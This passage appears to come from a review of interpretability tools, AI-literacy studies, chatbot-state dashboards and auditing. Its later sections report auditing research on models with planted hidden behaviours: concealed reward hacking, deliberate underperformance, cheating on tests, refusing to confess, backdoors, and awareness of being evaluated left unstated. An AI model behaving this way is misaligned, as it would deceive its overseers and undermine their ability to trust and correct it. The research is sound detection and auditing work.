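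These observations led to most of PatchLens's design. The grid prints words in its cells, so nobody has to decode a colour scale. Opening slides explain that the model is not the assistant people know from chat windows. Guided activities begin with prompts the designers have already checked, so that a beginner's first experiment works and its result is easy to interpret. Hints appear only on request and become more explicit, following the three degrees of guidance that Ceneda and colleagues described. Explanations of what a technique can and cannot show appear next to the result, since people are unlikely to remember a warning from an earlier screen.

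The first complete version was still hard to use. Nine philosophy students from a later year gave it an average of 51.9 on the System Usability Scale, well below the benchmark of 68. Two lost confidence in it after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading words. Lincroft and colleagues fixed the problem with spaces and moved more of the instructions into the tool. Two students found the grid crowded, but the team kept it dense so that people could see a prediction develop across many layers at once.

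### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues then randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either the revised PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. Afterwards, everyone answered thirteen multiple-choice questions. One asked what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The percentage is generated text, like the rest of the sentence. Another asked what a chatbot is doing when it explains its previous answer. The correct option was that it generates plausible text rather than reading from a record of its internal steps.

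| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated ability to explain the material, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned difficulty operating the interface | 11 | 3 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 3 | 13 |

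On the thirteen-question test, PatchLens users scored an average of 1.22 questions lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The interval includes both zero and a deficit large enough to matter to teachers, so the trial does not establish either that Transformer Explainer taught more or that the tools are equally good.

To claim equality, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say half a question, and show that the whole interval lies within that range. With 61 people, the margin of error is about 1.6 questions either way. Shrinking it to half a question would take roughly ten times as many people, and even then the measured difference would have to be very close to zero. The interval does make it unlikely that PatchLens has an advantage of more than about a third of a question.

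Other features of the trial make the gap hard to interpret. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens lesson avoids. Leaving that question out reduces the gap to 0.91. Including six people the researchers had excluded reduces the original gap to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in learning about AI.

More fundamentally, nobody took the test before the lesson, and there was no group without a lesson. Most participants already used generative AI several times a week, so they may have known some of the answers beforehand. The test also covered only material that both tools could teach. It did not cover what users can conclude from a patch, so the trial cannot show whether PatchLens users understood the experiments they had just performed.

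The difference in behaviour was much larger. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Both tools accept any text, but Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example, and nearly all of its users' own prompts just added words to that example. Each PatchLens activity includes a suggestion to try your own prompt, which partly explains the difference.

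Many people copied the form of a question and changed the content. In one activity, the prompt refers to an earlier conversation about a favourite colour and breaks off before naming it. The model has to guess the colour, because its only information is the text of the prompt. One user tried the same thing with a favourite pet. In another activity, false sums led the model to continue with false answers. Afterwards, another user typed "Cats are made up of small mice" and started a similar sentence about dogs. These are real experiments, in which the user varies one thing and has a reason to expect a particular result, but they are limited to the kinds of question the lesson's author thought of.

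PatchLens users reported lower mental demand, the only one of the four experience ratings that clearly differed between the groups. Ten of them rated the demand below 7, compared with two Transformer Explainer users. This isn't necessarily an advantage, since a lesson can also feel easier because it contains less to learn, and PatchLens introduces very few technical terms. Its users wrote about trouble dragging cells and navigating the grid, while Transformer Explainer users wrote about terms they did not understand. Both tools scored below the usability benchmark, with PatchLens at 59.1.

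Users' self-ratings may not reliably show how much they learned. The two groups felt about equally able to explain the material, but PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users answered 67%. Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%, and compared them with the scores on nine learning objectives. PatchLens users rated themselves above their accuracy on six objectives, and Transformer Explainer users did so on one.

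The conversion is arbitrary, since choosing 4 out of 5 does not mean expecting to get 75% of the answers right. Fifteen people gave themselves the same rating for everything. People who rated themselves higher overall did tend to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 in the two groups. But the ratings did not show which group had scored better, so a museum or school that used them to choose between the tools would have missed a possible gap in scores.

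### Whether people rely on chatbots differently afterwards

A student who can explain next-token prediction may still copy a wrong answer from a chatbot. None of the trials above measured how people later used chatbots. Studies of other short lessons have, and their results conflict.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year Estonian school students a text about ChatGPT. Half read only a general introduction. The others also read about how it works, its limitations and how to use it well, which took about four minutes in total. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong in four cases.

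Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for students who read only the introduction, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a significant difference. Across both kinds of puzzle, they made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the introduction-only group. If anything, the lesson made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

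The study's title is more definite than its data justify. The sample was so small that the longer text could have reduced students' acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. However, earlier experiments of this sort mostly used simulated AI advice rather than a real chatbot.

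A longer lesson that included practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models produce text and why they fail, and practised judging whether a prompt was good enough, checking the answer, and asking again. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

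Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable and had no earlier measure of ability in science, so the classes may have differed from the start. They also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker or less interested, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI had practically no correlation with their scores (0.01), which supports measuring what people do instead of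 asking them.

The most interactive of these lessons is *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a browser game in which players act as a language model in training. They first choose the most likely next token, then imitate example answers, and finally pick the reply that human raters would prefer. A running score shows how well the training is going. Of 274 adults, about half played the game and the others watched an eleven-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

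The odds that the chatbot persuaded someone were 42% lower among people who had played the game than among those who had seen the video. If it persuaded half of the video group, for example, it would persuade about 37% of the players. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 4% to 65%. Self-rated trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

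The game also included examples of manipulation and of how a chatbot can make a message more persuasive. Players may have resisted because they recognised those tactics, not because they understood training. Resistance is also not always an improvement, because the charity was real and someone who refuses every request has not learned to distinguish fair requests from fraudulent ones.

Lincroft and colleagues mention another positive result. In 2026, Vu, Cummings and Park found that inoculation training, which prepares people to resist misleading content, made students more likely to check ChatGPT's answers.

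Most of these findings fit the idea that hands-on lessons may work better than only reading about a model's limitations. The workshop pupils practised checking answers and later questioned the chatbot more. The players saw how persuasion works and then resisted it. The Estonian students, who only read about limitations, became less willing to accept right answers. But the studies also differ in lesson length, participants' age and task, so this explanation is a guess.

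If it is correct, there is little reason to expect PatchLens alone to help a nurse reject a wrong dose, because its users practise reading layers and moving activations, not checking answers. Researchers could test this by giving one group PatchLens, a second group practice in checking answers, and a third group both. A few weeks later, they could show everyone a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers and count how many of each kind each group accepted.

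## Dashboards that show users a chatbot's internal state

A dashboard can be on the screen while people read a chatbot's answer, whereas a lesson about chatbots can only help them with a doubtful answer if they remember it weeks later. Two research prototypes take readings from inside a language model and show them to users as percentages. TalkTuner shows what the model has inferred about the user, which the user can easily check, while Neural Transparency predicts a chatbot's personality, which is much harder to check.

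### How TalkTuner reads and changes the model's guesses

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel showing the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot is LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

Each reading comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Training one requires conversations with users whose characteristics are known. Chen and colleagues had no such collection, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play different kinds of user.

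To read the user's gender, the software adds the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the latest message and takes the activation for the last token, a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products to get a total z, and converts z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the activation were only two numbers, (2, 1), and the "male" probe had weights of 1.5 and −1, z would be 2 and the panel would show "male" at 88%. Each category has its own probe, and the panel shows the most likely category for each characteristic. The probes matched the assigned category 94% to 98% of the time on role-played conversations that the researchers had held back from training.

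Users can also pin a characteristic, for example by setting gender to male. The software then adds a fixed amount of the "male" direction to the activations in ten middle layers while the model writes its answer. Directions from the reading probes worked fairly well, but those from a second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's message, worked better. Chen and colleagues tested both sets on 30 questions per characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They gave GPT-4 two answers written under opposite settings and had it match each one to its setting. It matched them correctly on 93% to 100% of questions with the second set and 80% to 93% with the reading probes.

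Some changes were hard to foresee. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. When socioeconomic status was set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

### What nineteen users found

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, its dashboard's guesses about their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the guesses were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but the sample of eight men and eleven women is too small to establish a difference.

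A reading that is wrong about the user doesn't necessarily mean that the probe has failed. The dashboard showed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The reading apparently reflected how the model had classified him, which is what an auditor would want to know.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered the socioeconomic status setting. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel described them correctly. That is a weak reason for trust, since a chatbot can identify someone's gender correctly and still give poor travel advice. But trust also fell when people found something wrong. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match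 her profile.

The participants were mostly students and researchers, and these reports come from interviews. Five felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, but the group as a whole strongly wanted to see the panel, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) later examined what such probes detect. They point out that the role-played users in TalkTuner's training data mostly revealed their characteristics through stereotyped topics. They trained new probes on plain introductions, in which users either stated their characteristics or gave none, and then varied the topics separately. In all three models tested, stereotyped topics could override the gender a user had stated. Steering the activations back towards the stated identity largely corrected this.

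Like the logit lens, a probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared activations from matched conversations with and without cues to the user's identity. The size of the difference often correlated with how much the model's film recommendations changed, by up to 0.87. The link was weak for cues associated with white users, which didn't significantly change the recommendations of any of the five models. A dashboard could therefore display a confident guess that has no effect on the answer. Users also can't add up the dials to predict the combined effect, because when two kinds of cue appeared together, the change in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

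### From a persona vector to a percentage

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an interface for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its character. The interface is meant to show them how their chatbot would behave before they talk to it. It covers eight pairs of opposite traits, including empathetic and unempathetic, sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) and honest, and hallucinatory (making things up) and truthful.

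For each pair, the researchers calculate a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations. For empathy, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment, and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, responded to every situation under every prompt, which made 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini rated how empathetic each response was, and the researchers discarded those that didn't fit their prompt. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and then over all the responses of each kind. The persona vector b is the difference:

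b = mean activation of empathetic responses − mean activation of unempathetic responses

To score a user's system prompt, the software takes the activation a for the prompt's last token and measures how far it extends in the direction of b:

s = a·b / |b|

Here a·b is the same kind of sum of products as in the probe, and |b| is the length of b.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. If the empathetic responses average (5, 5) and the unempathetic ones average (2, 1), then b is (3, 4) and its length is 5. A prompt with the activation (4, 2) scores (4×3 + 2×4)/5 = 4.

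A score of 4 means little to a user, and the scores for different traits have very different ranges. Karny and colleagues therefore had Haiku write 50 more prompts per trait, designed to express the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. The software divides positive scores by the highest score among these prompts and negative scores by the size of the lowest. If those were 8 and −4, the chart would show:

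| Activation of the user's prompt | Score | Reading on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 4 | 50% empathetic |
| (0, 5) | 4 | 50% empathetic |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 25% empathetic |
| (1, −2) | −1 | 25% unempathetic |

So "50% empathetic" means half the score of the most extreme reference prompt, not that half of the replies will be empathetic. The first two prompts get the same reading although their activations are quite different, because the score measures only the part of each activation that lies along b.

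The third prompt has exactly the average activation of the unempathetic responses, yet the chart shows it as empathetic. This can happen because the formula measures from zero, not from the midpoint between the two averages. The real vectors come from responses and the scores from prompts, so it's unclear how large this problem is in practice, but users can't assume that 0% is neutral. Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

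The results appear as a sunburst chart, a circle with the user's chosen avatar in the middle. An inner ring groups the traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (grey). Each trait has a wedge outside this ring that gets longer as its score rises. Hovering over a wedge shows the percentage and a short description.

### How far to believe the wedges

Karny and colleagues checked the scores using prompts that Haiku wrote to express each trait at a level from 1 to 5. They fitted a straight line relating the score to the requested level and reported R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

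| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

The chart draws all of these the same way. A user worried about invented facts sees a wedge as crisp as the one for empathy, although the requested level accounts for only a third of the variation in the invented-facts score. Fading the less reliable wedges would at least warn users.

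Even a high R² shows only that the score reflects the behavior specified in the prompt, because the check did not compare scores with the chatbot's replies. This limitation matters most for hallucination, since a model can lack the facts even when the prompt instructs it to be completely truthful.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that a model can sound one way and act another. They built similar vectors for another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and added them to its activations while it played games about money. Adding the altruism vector raised the average gift in one game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Adding the forgiveness vector made the model's language more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in several. It talked about rebuilding trust while sending its partner smaller sums. Subtracting the altruism vector had weak and inconsistent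 effects, which suggests that a trait and its opposite may not lie on one line, as the sunburst's paired labels imply they do. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps the characters a model can adopt, similarly calls it "likely flawed" to assume that a chatbot's default persona corresponds to a single direction.

### Eighty people design a companion

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to design a chatbot that would offer emotional support, then chat with it for ten minutes. They could change the system prompt at any time. Forty-two saw the sunburst chart, and the others saw only definitions of the traits.

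| Measure | With the chart | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards, 1 to 7 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 0.042 |
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | 0.45 |

People who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour than people who didn't, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar scores. Those who saw the chart still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. Like PatchLens users' feeling that they could explain what they had learned, these ratings aren't evidence that anyone understood the model better.

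The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. The difference of 0.47 has a margin of error of about ±0.45. The group with the chart also seems to have started slightly more trusting, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Trust afterwards was one of ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the only one with a p-value below 0.05. Ten independent comparisons with no real effects would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such result.

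Participants also predicted their chatbot's traits before chatting. Karny and colleagues report that participants misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that could be analysed. For example, they overestimated empathy and honesty and underestimated sycophancy. But the researchers compared the predictions with the persona scores, not with the chatbot's behaviour. If someone expects 9 out of 10 for empathy and the chart shows 60%, either could be closer to how the chatbot talks. The predictions and percentages also use different scales, because 100% depends on Haiku's most extreme prompt. The researchers acknowledge that converting the ratings may have exaggerated the errors.

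The researchers saved every conversation, so they could find out whether people's predictions or the chart's scores were more accurate. They could ask raters who had seen neither to judge how empathetic or sycophantic each chatbot had been, then compare the predictions and scores with those ratings.

### Was the trust earned?

Karny and colleagues interpret the result favourably. People trusted the chatbot more but did not become more confident that they could predict it, so the chart did not seem to give them a false sense of control. The researchers suggest that people were reassured by seeing how their prompts affected the model, and that this openness is valuable because it supports informed consent, even if it gives users no control.

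But consent is informed only if the information is accurate, and the researchers haven't shown that the wedges predict behaviour. By the researchers' measure, the two groups also built similar chatbots, so the group with the chart had no evident reason for its greater trust. The other group may have been too suspicious, but the trial did not measure how much trust the chatbots deserved. One participant did describe the chart working as intended. It indicated that honesty was a low priority, despite an explicit request for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

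Any professional-looking chart might have had the same effect. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, 2019) reports that placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information, may produce levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. The study had 30 participants, who used a prototype that recommended food.

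The closest precedent for a fake dashboard is a meter that supposedly judged how positive or negative people's writing was as they typed about emotional experiences, but actually moved at random. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker found in *Dice in the Black Box* that users may trust such a system too much. Many could not tell that the movement was random, according to a summary of the research, *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*.

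Experts can be misled as well. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 people with relevant expertise judged a model from different explanations of it. Misleading explanations led them to trust a model that people distrusted when they saw how it worked. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A company that chooses which traits its dashboard shows could exploit this by leaving out the embarrassing ones.

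Other experiments found no such effect. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not increase reported trust in any condition, and people distrusted a bad classifier whatever explanation they saw. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who received none. People may resist an empty explanation when they have opinions of their own, as they do about songs, but few have an opinion about how strongly a system prompt activates a sycophancy vector.

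### Does interactivity help?

Letting people explore an explanation might make them more critical. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time and decided again. Some could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, for example by changing an applicant's income and seeing whether the prediction changed. Others got the same kinds of explanation from a chatbot, which either offered fixed menus or used GPT-4 to answer freely.

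| Explanations | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with menus | 89% | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot using GPT-4 | 89% | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. With the dashboard, people abandoned their own correct answers much more often, and the gain in accuracy was not significant. Saliency maps also tend to make people agree with a mistaken AI. The most fluent interface was the most harmful, and its users were also the worst at identifying which facts the AI relied on.

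All of these explanations were genuine, so accurate readings alone don't prevent misplaced trust. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interactivity, because no participants saw the same explanations in a fixed form. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. Their 42 participants all used charts explaining a model that predicted bicycle rentals. To help interpret the charts, one group had a chatbot and the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. The pilot found no difference in performance between the two groups.

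### A dashboard with wrong readings

Kruschel and colleagues also included a model with known faults, which the trial of Neural Transparency lacked, so they could test whether people noticed the faults. They had trained the model on too little data, and it predicted more rentals in high winds, for example.

A trial of a chatbot dashboard could combine known faults with deliberately wrong readings. Researchers would prepare one sound chatbot and one that flatters users and invents facts, and have people rate many replies to confirm the difference. Each participant would get one of the chatbots, with correct readings, wrong readings or no chart. For the wrong readings, it would be better to show each chatbot with the other's readings, because participants might recognize random readings as false, and readings from another participant's companion chatbot might be nearly right, since most people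 want a kind one. Participants would rate their trust after seeing the chart but before chatting, and learn about the deception at the end.

Here are two invented sets of results, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Chatbot and chart | If people use the readings | If any chart impresses them |
|---|---|---|
| Either chatbot, no chart | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Sound chatbot, correct readings | 5.9 | 5.6 |
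| Faulty chatbot, correct readings | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Sound chatbot, wrong readings | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Faulty chatbot, wrong readings | 5.8 | 5.6 |

In the first set, correct readings lower average trust to 4.85 because they show people which chatbot is faulty. This would count as a failure in a trial that tested only for higher trust. In the second set, the chart raises trust by half a point whatever it shows. Karny and colleagues' result is compatible with the second set, since they had no wrong readings for comparison.

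Participants could also ask the chatbot factual questions and decide which answers to accept. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* did this with difficult science and maths problems, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct accepted 75% and 58%. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted 68% and 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences are uncertain, but a useful dashboard should produce the last result, where people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they would from the answers alone.

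Such a trial would have to be larger than the one with 80 people. It would need about 75 people per group to reliably detect a difference in trust as large as the one Karny and colleagues reported. If the difference in trust between correct and wrong readings were half as large, it would need about 300 per group.

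## What an auditor can and cannot conclude from such tools

A trial with deliberately wrong readings would show whether a dashboard misleads people on average. But an auditor must defend a conclusion about one particular model, often to people who would prefer that conclusion to be wrong.

Suppose the hospital asks its pharmacist to turn her browsing into an audit. In her first 200 answers, feature 4,417, the one for dosage instructions, seemed more active when the chatbot's advice was unsafe. Before collecting more answers, she has to write down the exact question she will test, who will judge which answers are unsafe, and what result would make her drop the claim. For example, she could test whether, on 400 new questions about medicines, the feature is at least a fifth more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones of similar length.

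An auditor needs a record that lets someone else repeat her work: the prompts, the exact version of the model, the settings, the feature's label and its date, and how many features she opened before choosing that one. She also needs to know how often her method is wrong, and to be independent of the model's developer, who should not be able to choose her questions or edit her report. A better interface could keep the record, but it can't make her independent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Raji and colleagues that found five common limitations of algorithm audits: scope, independence, level of access, professionalism, and public disclosure of methods and results.

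Auditing a model does not require looking inside it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adopts a definition in which an auditor repeatedly queries an algorithm and observes its output. Feature catalogues and circuit graphs are worth an auditor's time only if they reveal something that queries would miss.

### From a flag to a finding

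Suppose a pharmacist is examining 12,000 features of a chatbot, and 1 in 100 affects whether its advice is safe. A tool that flags 90% of the features that matter and 5% of the rest would flag 108 features that affect safety and 594 that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that matter | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Features that don't | 594 | 11,286 | 11,880 |
| All features | 702 | 11,298 | 12,000 |

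Only 108 of the 702 flagged features, or about 15%, are relevant. The tool is rarely wrong about any one feature, but irrelevant features are so common that false flags outnumber correct ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a feature further. If 1 feature in 10 were relevant, about 67% of the same tool's flags would be correct, so the pharmacist can't interpret a flag without some idea of how common relevant features are.

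A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would pass 97 of the 108 relevant features and 30 of the 594 irrelevant ones, so 77% of the features that passed both tests would be relevant. But if the tool flagged most of the 594 only because unsafe answers tend to be long, a second test on other long answers would pass nearly all of them.

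Each unflagged feature has only about a 0.1% chance of mattering, but 12 of them do, so the pharmacist could not report that the tool had found every feature that matters.

This arithmetic depends on the 90% and the 5%. Nobody knows those rates for a real chatbot, because nobody has a list of the features that matter in it. Researchers can only estimate how well an auditing method works by trying it on models where they already know the answer, usually because they planted the fault.

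### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, people search a model for a fault without knowing what the experimenters planted. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue high scores by illegitimate means and to conceal this. Three of the four teams of researchers found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

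Three successes out of four show that such an audit can work, but give little indication of how often, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Experimenters cannot simply run the game again, because the teams now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Four models had each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method on one model in each pair and a stronger method on the other.

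The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Investigations that succeeded |
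|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, which the agent used by itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A version of the model pushed towards honesty through its activations | 22.3% |

Tools for inspecting the models' internals had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoder features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

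The exceptions included some models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 investigations through chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the second model's varied prompts.

The agent often had useful evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. One of its active features was labelled as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. The models pushed towards honesty reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent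 gap. People may have a similar gap, since ELIA's displays overwhelmed some students.

These results do not show that auditors should ignore a model's internals. The most successful tool had the models continue raw text with no chat formatting. It worked best, with success rates of 83% to 87%, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it led them to produce similar documents. Real chatbots seldom acquire their faults by training on 40,000 documents that describe those faults. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

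The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and a tool that describes activations in English also all drew on 50 general prompts, a limitation that an interactive interface could remove. One planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, might leave no trace unless someone in the prompt claimed to work at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find it. An auditor who could type in a suspicious prompt and inspect the activations might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

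### When the search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden fault, runs one investigation and finds nothing. If investigations never raised false alarms, this result would lower the chance of a fault to 33% for the easiest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. For the hardest group, where the success rate was 22.2%, it would lower the chance only to 44%. The auditor of a real model doesn't know which group the model resembles.

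Running more investigations with the same tool can reveal a fault that the first one missed by bad luck, but not a kind of fault that the tool can't detect.

The experiment also could not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. And an agent allowed ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong. A regulator is unlikely to accept a list of ten possible faults of which one might be real. Adding unmodified models to the benchmark and allowing only one guess would better estimate the error rate an auditor has to state.

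Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because training a model on a single behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of it. Shone and Dunlap used such changes in their November 2026 study by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on models with planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, and found that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Outside auditors could repeat this only if the developer also gave them the original model.

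The same study shows more clearly what internal evidence can add. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then show that it fails a test on it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only repeated the developer's test would have concluded, like the developer, that the knowledge was gone.

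Tools that translate activations into text helped an AI agent find a planted motivation, and they have also been useful on a real model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt, which is the right way to treat a lead. However, they were examining their own company's model.

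The auditors in all these tests were researchers or AI agents, so the tests don't show what a lay person could find with the same tools.

### Audits by ordinary users

Lay people have audited algorithms successfully, but the tools they used show what a system does, not what happens inside it. Experts can miss a problem because they lack the cultural knowledge to recognise it, or because it arises only when people use the system in ways the experts didn't expect. A feature catalogue wouldn't fix this, since an expert who doesn't know that a word is an insult won't know to look for it.

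In *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), 17 people without technical training audited Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. News sites use it to moderate comment sections. A thorough audit would normally require people to rate thousands of comments by hand. The researchers' tool, IndieLabel, reduces this to about 20 (Stanford HAI, *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits*, 2022).

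IndieLabel users rate 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the borderline. IndieLabel compares these ratings with those of the many people who rated comments for Perspective's training data, and in about 30 seconds predicts how the user would rate all the other comments. The user picks a topic or creates one from a list of words, and a chart shows where Perspective disagrees with the predicted ratings. The user can read those comments, select examples and write a report for the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

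The participants found problems that earlier expert audits had reported, and others that few people had noticed. Perspective flagged too little of the veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and too many uses of slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

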